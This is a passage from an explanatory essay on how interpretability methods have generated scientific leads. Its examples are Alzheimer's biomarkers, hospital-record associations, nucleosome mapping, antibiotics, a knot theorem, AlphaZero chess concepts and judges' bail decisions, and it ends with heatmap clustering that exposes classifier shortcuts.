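A study from January 2026 used a classifier that closely resembles the invented Alzheimer's classifier discussed earlier. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente, which builds AI models for biology, had trained a foundation model called Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Its researchers then built a classifier on top of Pleiades that combines information from a person's DNA fragments to predict whether that person has Alzheimer's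 disease. They trained it on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. The two groups were similar in age and sex.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company investigated what the classifier used. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in a good result. The work had four steps:

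- Goodfire trained small models to read known properties of a fragment from Pleiades' last layer. They could read methylation and length accurately, and the fragment's place in the genome less well. This showed what information was available to the classifier, but not what it used.
- A sparse autoencoder split the activity of that layer into features, and relevance scores picked out nine that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was a surprise, because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation.
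- Goodfire then left Pleiades aside and measured fragment lengths directly. Seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidates. It resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that were selected at least 90 times.
- A simple model, logistic regression, combined these 11 measurements into a score, and Goodfire tested it on 25 people from a different cohort.

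The result is an AUROC, the area under a curve that plots a test's true positives against its false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s_{\text{patient}} > s_{\text{healthy}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. Goodfire built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which types of cell the fragments came from:

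| Measurements used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length barely excludes the score expected from guessing. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the evidence that length works better is weak. An interval for the difference between the two would be more informative, since both models scored the same 25 people. The figure of 0.84 is probably slightly too high, because Goodfire tried six sets of measurements on this small group and 0.84 was the highest result.

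The last two steps are the strongest part of the design. The simple model uses measured lengths, so its result doesn't depend on whether the sparse autoencoder or the relevance scores described Pleiades correctly. If the explanation had been wrong, the lead would have been useless, and testing on the new cohort would probably have shown that.

Goodfire warns that the explanation can't show "whether those features reflect underlying disease biology or artifacts of data collection". For example, storing the patients' blood for longer might have changed the lengths of the fragments. The second cohort differed in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis and possibly in how laboratories processed the samples, so many artefacts wouldn't have helped the model there. But Goodfire acknowledges the data cover a limited range of places and people. The same model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's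 disease, no better than guessing, which suggests it doesn't detect brain disease in general.

The explanation's contribution is harder to judge. Researchers already use fragment lengths to look for early cancer, so someone might have tried them for Alzheimer's disease anyway. Goodfire claims only that interpretability helps to decide which hypotheses to test first, and the study is a reasonable example. Larger validation studies were under way when Goodfire published the result.

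### Thousands of associations in hospital records

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to 41,628 patients who had had an abdominal CT scan. Foundation models turned the scans, the radiologists' written reports and laboratory results into lists of numbers, and sparse autoencoders split these lists into 4,285 features. The researchers then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diseases one to four years after the scan.

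This gave 604,185 combinations of a feature and a disease. At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, about 30,000 of them would look significant by chance. Holland and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{604{,}185} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-8}$$

Among the 14,652 patients at the first hospital site, 4,463 associations passed this much stricter test. They involved 397 features, which the paper calls concepts. The researchers then fixed the list and tested it on three other groups of patients:

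| Group | Patients | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hold-out | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| First external site | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Second external site, in another state | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The second external site had too few laboratory results, so its figure covers only the scans and reports. The threshold for replication was also looser, allowing about 5 per cent of the successful replications to be false. The replication rates partly reflect the size of each group, because a real but weak association can easily be missed in a few thousand patients.

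Many of the associations were already known. A concept for cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, predicted liver cancer in all four groups. At the first site, each increase of one standard deviation in the concept multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.45. Calcified arteries predicted heart attacks. Finding known associations makes the method more credible, but it missed the well-established link between abnormal cholesterol and heart disease as a major predictor, perhaps because so many of the patients took statins. An association missing from Glyph's list may therefore still exist.

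An association can also replicate everywhere and still mislead. For example, fluid in the abdomen predicts liver cancer, but cirrhosis causes both. Holland and colleagues adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol, smoking and ten other closely related concepts. They used double machine learning. In outline, this method predicts both the concept and the disease from these other variables, then tests whether the unpredicted parts are still related. At the first site, only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8 per cent) held after adjustment. Fluid in the abdomen had been linked to ten liver diseases and remained linked to one.

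Adjustment can remove too much or too little. If a concept leads to a disease through an intermediate condition, adjusting for that condition hides a real effect. The researchers used a correlation cut-off to try to exclude such conditions from the adjustment, but they report that the results were sensitive to the cut-off chosen. They also say that an association that survives adjustment does not prove causation.

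The most intriguing concept is a pattern that nobody can fully describe in scans of the region around the liver and gall bladder. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases. Of these associations, 91, 93 and 73 replicated in the other three groups, and 52 remained after adjustment at the first site. The pattern was most common in patients who had had their gall bladder removed, but neither that nor the liver conditions the researchers examined accounted for its predictions. They suggest that the image model may have learned an unrecognised sign of disease throughout the body. Since the pattern predicted two thirds of the diseases tested, it could also be a sign of general frailty that the adjustment didn't capture. People can't use the pattern as an explanation until radiologists can say what to look for.

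Another, more practical concept marked severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel and predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Earlier research had already linked bowel obstruction to infection, but radiologists' reports did not consistently mention the swelling.

To see whether the concepts add to existing knowledge, Holland and colleagues had an AI agent screen 342,647 papers for published predictors of 21 diseases. It found 411 that they could test. Adding ten Glyph concepts per disease to these predictors raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for some diseases, such as sepsis (0.673 to 0.706), but not significant for Alzheimer's disease (0.840 to 0.842). The comparison probably favours Glyph somewhat, because its concepts came from patients with abdominal scans, like those in the test, whereas many of the published predictors came from other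 groups.

Another weakness is that the diagnoses came from codes in hospital records, so some patients may already have had a disease that nobody had recorded. In those cases Glyph would have detected the disease rather than predicted it.

### Separating biology from a laboratory artefact

In the Alzheimer's study, nobody could tell whether the signal came from the disease or from the handling of the blood. Working with yeast, researchers at the Stowers Institute in Kansas City found a way to separate a biological signal from the effects of a lab procedure. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, whose positions affect which genes a cell can use. To map them, biologists add an enzyme that digests the DNA between the spools, then sequence the remaining pieces. But the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, so the map reflects this bias as well as the positions of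 the nucleosomes.

McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, trained a neural network to predict this map from the DNA sequence. Most explanations give each letter one score for its effect on the whole predicted map. Their method, called PISA, gives each letter a separate score for every position in the map. A letter that helps to place a nucleosome should affect both ends of the surviving piece equally. A letter that merely attracts the enzyme affects only the nearby end. For a letter near the left end, the enzyme's share is therefore

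$$B_{\text{left}} = P_{\text{left}} - P_{\text{right}}$$

where P is the letter's score for each end. If a letter scores 5 for the left end and 2 for the right, the nucleosome accounts for 2 and the enzyme for the other 3.

The researchers used these differences to train a separate model of the enzyme's preferences and removed their effect from the main model. Before the correction, a search for motifs returned many that only reflected the enzyme's preferences. Afterwards it returned recognisable ones, such as those that the proteins Abf1 and Reb1 bind to. Biologists already knew that these motifs affect nucleosomes, so this part of the work recovered existing knowledge. It depended on knowing in advance how the enzyme works and that a nucleosome has two ends. There is no comparably simple rule for identifying the effects of blood storage.

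In data from fruit flies, PISA also revealed that a repeated CA sequence made the DNA less accessible at its centre and more accessible on both sides. The negative and positive scores added up to nearly zero, so a researcher looking only at ordinary total scores would have concluded that the sequence did nothing.

The team then tested the yeast model in living cells. They used it to find up to three single-letter DNA changes that would move a nucleosome off a particular binding site near the gene *PHO5*. Two of the proposed changes created a new Abf1 motif. The researchers edited the yeast's DNA accordingly, mapped the nucleosomes again, and found that the nucleosome had moved as predicted. They also made two other designed strains, of which one behaved as predicted and the other did not.

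Two successes in three trials are encouraging, but the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent. The edits also tested the model's predictions more than any new biological rule, because the effect of Abf1 was already known. The more original claim is that several runs of the letter A can together form a boundary between neighbouring regions of folded DNA. The researchers used the model to simulate inserting motifs throughout the genome and found 4,498 places that blocked the motifs' effects. More than half lay within 100 letters of a boundary that other scientists had measured by a different technique. This is good evidence of an association, but none of the three edited strains tested whether runs of A create the boundaries.

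### A new class of antibiotics

The antibiotic study went furthest in the laboratory. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises the work, which appeared in *Nature*. Wong, Collins and their colleagues tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis, and whether they killed three types of human cell. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to predict the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds. They then selected for high predicted activity, low toxicity, a new structure and suitable chemical properties, which left 3,646 compounds, about one in 3,300.

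The explanations, which the researchers call rationales, were parts of molecules. A search program repeatedly removed atoms and bonds from a compound and used the network to score what was left. If a whole molecule has a predicted activity of 0.8 and a fragment with half its atoms still scores 0.7, the prediction depends mainly on that fragment. Fragments suit chemists better than a score for each atom would, because compounds with the same active fragment form a structural class that chemists can study and modify together.

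The team calculated rationales for 380 compounds and tested the compounds in the laboratory. They then concentrated on one rationale that two of the compounds shared. Both compounds were effective against bacteria that resist several drugs, including MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that methicillin doesn't kill. One also reduced MRSA in two kinds of infected mice, including mice with a hard-to-treat thigh infection. The compounds appear to work by disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, they do this without substantially damaging human cell membranes.

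This confirms experimentally that the compounds work, independently of the neural network, but it is less direct evidence for the explanation. If the rationale is correct, we would expect two active molecules to share a fragment, but they may have other parts in common too. Chemists might also have noticed the shared fragment by comparing the two molecules once both had proved active. Still, with hundreds of candidates, a program that sorts them by the part that seems to matter saves a good deal of work.

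After a result in mice, a compound still has many tests to pass before it can become a medicine. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, report that in traditional drug development about 90 per cent of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of human trials. This compound may have a better chance, since it has already passed some early tests. The team gave its findings for further analysis to Phare Bio, a nonprofit organisation that Collins helped to start.

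### How strong each finding is

The grade belongs to a finding, not to a whole study, because one paper can confirm a familiar effect in the laboratory and leave its most original claim untested:

| Finding | Evidence so far | Test that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Splice-site motif | Recovery of a known fact | None needed |
| Runs of G in enhancers | Association within one collection | Remove the runs from living cells and measure gene activity |
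| Fragment length in Alzheimer's disease | Association replicated in 25 people | Larger cohorts with records of how each sample was handled |
| Glyph's associations | Many replicated in up to three groups | Follow new patients, using diagnostic criteria set in advance |
| New Abf1 motif moves a nucleosome | Known effect, confirmed by editing yeast | More designed strains |
| Runs of A form boundaries | Agreement with separate measurements | Edit the runs and measure the boundaries again |
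| New class of antibiotics | Confirmed in cultures and mice | Trials in people |

The better-supported findings did not depend on trust in the system, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had made a condition for learning from it. The antibiotic team tested its compounds on bacteria, and Goodfire replaced Pleiades with a model using 11 measurements before testing the idea on new people. The model only had to be good enough to make the tests worth running. Some tests take far more work than others. A laboratory can test 380 compounds, but nobody could run a clinical trial for each of Glyph's 4,463 associations.

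Glyph comes closest to showing how often a lead from an explanation turns out to be right, because Holland and colleagues fixed a complete list of associations and reported how many failed. Between a quarter and just under a half did not replicate, depending on the group of patients, and nearly three quarters did not hold after adjustment for confounders at the first site. These rates apply to a search that had already discarded more than 99 per cent of its candidates. A surprising feature in one model's explanation has not been filtered in this way, so it probably deserves less confidence.

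## Discoveries followed up by proof or by tests on people

Mathematicians can prove a finding, whereas data from new patients can only make a medical finding more or less likely. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues, a team of mathematicians and Google DeepMind researchers, reported in *Nature* how relevance scores had led them to a theorem about knots. Duede used their work to distinguish finding an idea from justifying it. The details also show how much the team still had to do after the scores had indicated where to look.

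### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string moves, provided it isn't cut. One invariant is the signature, σ, a whole number. Mathematicians calculate it from a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a bent wire, by recording how loops drawn on the surface twist around one another.

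Other invariants come from geometry. For nearly all the knots in the standard tables, the space around the string has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which straight lines spread apart faster than on a flat sheet. Any measurement in that geometry is an invariant of the knot. One is the volume of the space, which is finite. Others describe a thin tube around the string. On this tube, the meridian is a loop that goes once around the string, and the longitude is a loop that runs once along it. Mathematicians write the length and direction of each loop as a complex number, μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude.

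The team suspected that the signature was related to the geometry. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants, and it did far better than guessing. They then used gradients to score the inputs. Three stood out, and all three described the meridian and the longitude. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope:

$$\text{slope} = \text{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)$$

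The slope measures how far the longitude runs in the meridian's direction, in units of the meridian's length. If μ = 2 and λ = 8 + 5i, then λ/μ = 4 + 2.5i and the slope is 4. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature, so this knot should have a signature of about 2. The figure-eight knot, which is the same as its mirror image, has a slope and a signature of exactly 0.

Their first conjecture was that the gap between the two could never be much larger than the volume:

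$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| < c_1 \text{vol} + c_2$$

with the same constants c₁ and c₂ for every hyperbolic knot. Large collections of knots agreed with it. But the mathematicians then constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form, so the conjecture was false. Testing on more knots from the same collections would probably not have revealed this, for the same reason that a random split doesn't expose a classifier that detects grass.

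To repair the conjecture, they turned to another input with a high score, the injectivity radius, which measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes. With it they could prove that

$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le \frac{c \text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3}$$

for some constant c. If the injectivity radius is 0.5, the volume is multiplied by 8, and if it is 0.1, by 1,000. The theorem therefore says little about knots whose surrounding space is very narrow somewhere, and any family of knots that breaks the first conjecture has to be of this kind.

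*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) gives the proofs, including one of a sharper result. The sharper result corrects the slope for certain short loops in the space around the knot, so the gap is at most a linear function of the volume. The proof constructs a surface whose complexity is at most a fixed multiple of the volume and uses it to estimate the signature. Because the proof doesn't use the network, misleading scores could have wasted the mathematicians' time but not led them to a false theorem.

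The scores reduced a long list of invariants to three and later suggested what the conjecture lacked. They did not supply the formula for the slope, the counterexamples or the proof.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The mathematicians could write down what they had learned, but it is less clear what the chess players learned in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, researchers can find many human chess concepts in its network, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Schut and her colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

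The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of each position and prefers one. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity along the preferred line and some inferior ones, then looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave the preferred line the higher total at each step. Suppose the activity of two neurons is (3, 1) in the good line and (1, 1) in the bad one. A weight of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the second gives totals of 3 and 1. These weights are the concept, which doesn't need a name, and other positions in which they separate good lines from bad ones serve as puzzles for teaching it.

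This procedure produces many useless concepts, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in the concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it on some of those puzzles and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if the student improved, and the researchers compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

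The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran human and AlphaZero games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity, u, from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept v out of k patterns from one set or the other:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\left\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\right\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\left\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}}\right\|^2$$

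A positive score means that AlphaZero's patterns rebuild the concept more accurately. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 concepts, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score compares only games, so an idea that a grandmaster knows but that seldom comes up in play would still count as new. Schut and colleagues accept that any judgement of novelty in chess is partly subjective, since a complex idea nearly always resembles a familiar one.

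Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
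|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the paper describes no control group of players. Anyone who has just seen a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero will expect the next answer to be strange too, and may find it without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level are less open to it because they look for unobvious moves anyway. The test of the AI student did include a comparison with random positions. The test of the players could have included a similar comparison, for example by teaching some concepts with AlphaZero puzzles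 that belonged to other concepts.

The statistics also look too favourable. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as independent. The gain would still be more than twice the error, so it probably isn't just luck, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies. The authors call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

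In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas without that pawn move White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn close to the white king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

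The researchers find it hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces, but warn that this may not capture it. Marking only the chosen move can also miss what a player saw. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

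### What judges respond to in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, wanted a finding that people could put into words. They studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, at which judges decide whether a defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Judges detained 23.3 per cent of the defendants in the data.

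The model predicts the judge's decision. It doesn't predict what the defendant will do, and Ludwig and Mullainathan reject any such reading as phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the head. With the criminal record, current charge, age, sex and photograph, the model had an AUROC of 0.780. With only the pixels of the photograph, it still reached 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for

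$$\frac{0.625 - 0.5}{0.780 - 0.5} \approx 45\%$$

of the predictable part of the decisions. Measured by the share of variance explained, the figure is 0.03 out of 0.11, or about 27 per cent. Both percentages refer to what the model could predict, which was not much. The face explains only about 3 per cent of all the variation in judges' decisions.

Known effects did not explain most of this. Age, sex, race, skin tone, four traits that psychologists had studied (such as how trustworthy a face looks) and people's own guesses together explained 22 per cent of the variation in the model's predictions. People shown photographs of two defendants matched for sex, race and age picked the one the judge had detained only 51.4 per cent of the time.

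Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces to learn what the model had found, because a heatmap would not have revealed it. When they tried a heatmap on a model that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because age shows almost everywhere. Even a more selective heatmap would not have shown how the highlighted part must change to alter the prediction. To make each pair, their software started from one face and changed it step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. A second network, trained to produce realistic mug shots, kept each result looking like a real photograph. The two faces in a pair were as alike as possible except in whatever affected the prediction.

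The researchers paid online workers to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, and told them after each guess whether they were right. They did this instead of interpreting the pairs themselves because people can read their own ideas into such pictures, as they do with inkblots. The workers' accuracy rose from slightly above 50 per cent to nearly 70. They then described the difference in their own words, and more than 30 per cent mentioned how well groomed the person looked, according to Bocconi University.

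Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the model's predictions. This check was needed because the workers had seen only artificial faces, and the feature they named might not have been relevant to real defendants. The researchers then made new pairs of faces that did not differ in grooming. The workers described the difference in these pairs as a wide or puffy face, which the paper calls "heavy-faced".

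Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness of face. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who see these hearings in their work, had not known about either feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings held when they repeated the analysis on these cases.

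Judges might have had good reason to rely on a defendant's face if it were a fair sign of risk. The researchers tested this with a rough calculation. A one-unit rise in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest raised the detention rate by 0.61, and a one-unit rise in the face score raised it by 0.70. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, one unit of face score would have to correspond to 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, units of risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among those in jail, but the link would have to be nearly five times as strong in that group for the average across all defendants to reach 1.14.

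Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. They are right to be cautious, because rearrests also depend on the police, who may respond to faces too, and because the judges heard things in court that were not in the data.

These correlations also don't prove that grooming caused any judge's decision. In a separate experiment, volunteers played the judge and saw criminal records with faces that the researchers had randomly altered. They were more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the alterations were random, the experiment shows that appearance influenced the volunteers' decisions, but those decisions were imaginary. A similar test on real judges would be much harder to arrange.

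### Improving without being able to state the rule

The court study produced two phrases that anyone can use, while the grandmasters solved more puzzles without a description of what they had learned. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted the phrases because people who learn only that one set of defendants is more likely to go to jail than another can't apply that to anyone else. If people know that skin colour affects detention, they can ask whether it also affects whom the police stop, and whether the effect is weaker at night, when skin colour is harder to see.

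By this standard, the grandmasters' gain was real but limited. They did better on positions they had not seen before, so they hadn't merely memorised answers. But a player who can't state an idea can't easily tell a colleague when it applies, and nobody can look for a counterexample, as the mathematicians did with their first conjecture. The scores also measure how well the players imitated AlphaZero, because its moves determined which answers were correct. Measuring imitation is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is beyond doubt, but it would be much less reasonable for a model of a disease.

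Physicists may find such knowledge harder to accept than chess players do. Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. These views appear in Grace Huckins's *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, a book excerpt that *MIT Technology Review* published on 30 November and that Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises.

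Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the chess study, is more interested in how much people can learn. She borrows an idea from teaching, the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The study used world champions because they were the people most likely to have AlphaZero's ideas within that zone. Kim told Huckins that the work feels urgent because she wants her young children to become experts in something and to keep the satisfaction of understanding it deeply. The excerpt gives three reasons for doubt: nobody can easily judge how completely the grandmasters understood the ideas, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they couldn't explain to their peers.

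Requiring discoveries to be put into words also limits what can be found. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce a wholly new concept, because someone has to name each discovery using existing ideas. Some evidence suggests that this excludes a good deal. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may still use those concepts in a form that the researchers' method doesn't detect, but they may also use ideas for which chess players have no words.

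Some parts of science are closer to chess than the excerpt suggests. Radiologists, for example, learn partly by looking at many scans and hearing the diagnosis, and nobody can yet describe Glyph's pattern around the liver and gall bladder. Researchers could show radiologists pairs of scans that differ in this pattern and give them feedback, as the court study did with faces. A control group would practise on pairs that differed in something else. Researchers could then test the radiologists on new patients, checking their predictions against the diseases that later developed rather than the model's scores. If the first group became better at predicting disease, the pattern would be of some use even before anyone could describe it.

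## Experiments on flagging erratic behaviour without understanding it

The third reason for explaining decisions is that explanations might help detect erratic behaviour even when nobody can describe the pattern in them. Software would compare thousands of explanations and report any that don't fit. This would be worthwhile only if it caught faults that checking the inputs or outputs misses.

### Grouping heatmaps by similarity

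Lapuschkin and colleagues ran spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) on one class of pictures at a time:

1. LRP produces a heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. The software shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.
3. It links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most, which produces a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them.
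4. It calculates the graph's eigenvalues, numbers that indicate how many separate groups the graph contains.
5. It sorts the heatmaps into groups, and a person looks at them.

The fourth step needs some algebra. Let w_ij be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't. Put these numbers in a table W, and put the number of links of each heatmap on the diagonal of another table, D. The graph's Laplacian is

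$$L = D - W$$

Now give each heatmap i a value v_i. Multiplying L by this list of values gives, for heatmap i,

$$(Lv)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some list v, not all zeros, satisfies Lv = λv. Here v holds one value for each heatmap, and Lv is zero for every heatmap only if linked heatmaps always have equal values. The eigenvalue zero therefore occurs once for each group of linked heatmaps that has no links to the rest.

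Take five heatmaps. The first three highlight a horse and are all linked to one another, while the last two highlight a source tag and are linked only to each other:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The lists (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) both give zero. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean that there are two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins one of the horse heatmaps to one of the tag heatmaps, the second eigenvalue rises only to about 0.08, and a large gap still follows it. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such gaps, using a version of the Laplacian that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

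### Four groups of horses

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. The four groups corresponded to a horse with its rider, a source tag in upright pictures, a source tag in wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding equipment. The tag formed two groups, probably because its position in the shrunken heatmap depends on the picture's shape, so the number of groups does not equal the number of faults.

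The researchers also ran the analysis on the pictures themselves. The largest gap then came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group, and the software sorted the pictures mainly by scene and colour. Comparing the two models' average precision class by class didn't expose the problem either. Birds, dogs and sheep stood out, but horses, boats and aeroplanes did not.

This is good evidence that the heatmaps added something, although they were compared with a weak method of screening the input images. Shrinking a photograph to 20 by 20 cells almost erases a small tag, whereas a modern image model might have grouped the tagged pictures by their printed text. The researchers had found the tag by eye before they ran SpRAy, so the horse pictures show only that it can recover a known fault. The aeroplane pictures are a better test because nobody knew about their fault beforehand.

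### Aeroplanes and padded borders

The neural network in the same study needed square pictures. To make them, the researchers shrank each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels, then filled the rest of the square by copying the border pixels outwards. This common practice produces smooth blue bands above and below a photograph of a plane in a clear sky.

SpRAy found unusually large gaps among the network's eigenvalues for aeroplanes. One small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders, which suggested that the network was using the padding as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps of all twenty classes by eye.

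Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the idea by making the pictures square in other ways. In pictures of aeroplanes, every alternative to copying the border lowered the aeroplane score on average, with random noise lowering it most and sky-blue padding least. In pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, padded above and below, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, padded at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the planes, but the researchers warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms.

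Clustering the photographs would also have divided this class, because some show planes in flight and others show planes on the ground. Someone looking at those groups would have had no reason to suspect the padding.

The aeroplane case supports only part of the third reason. Software identified a class worth examining, but an expert in the model, though not necessarily in aeroplanes, had to look at the group, notice the borders, remember how the pictures had been prepared and think of a test. A hospital manager who saw only the eigenvalues would have known just that the network treated some pictures differently, which isn't necessarily a fault.

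### Scoring a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues of twenty classes is manageable, but ImageNet has a thousand. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, replaced this reading with a score for how clearly the heatmaps of a class separate into groups. The score compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. Suppose each heatmap is a single point on a line. Groups at 0 and 2 and at 10 and 12 have a ratio of

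$$\frac{(1-6)^2 + (11-6)^2}{1+1+1+1} = \frac{50}{4} = 12.5$$

where 1 and 11 are the group averages and 6 is their midpoint. Moving the second group to 3 and 5 lowers the ratio to about 1.1. The software averages such ratios over several ways of grouping the heatmaps.

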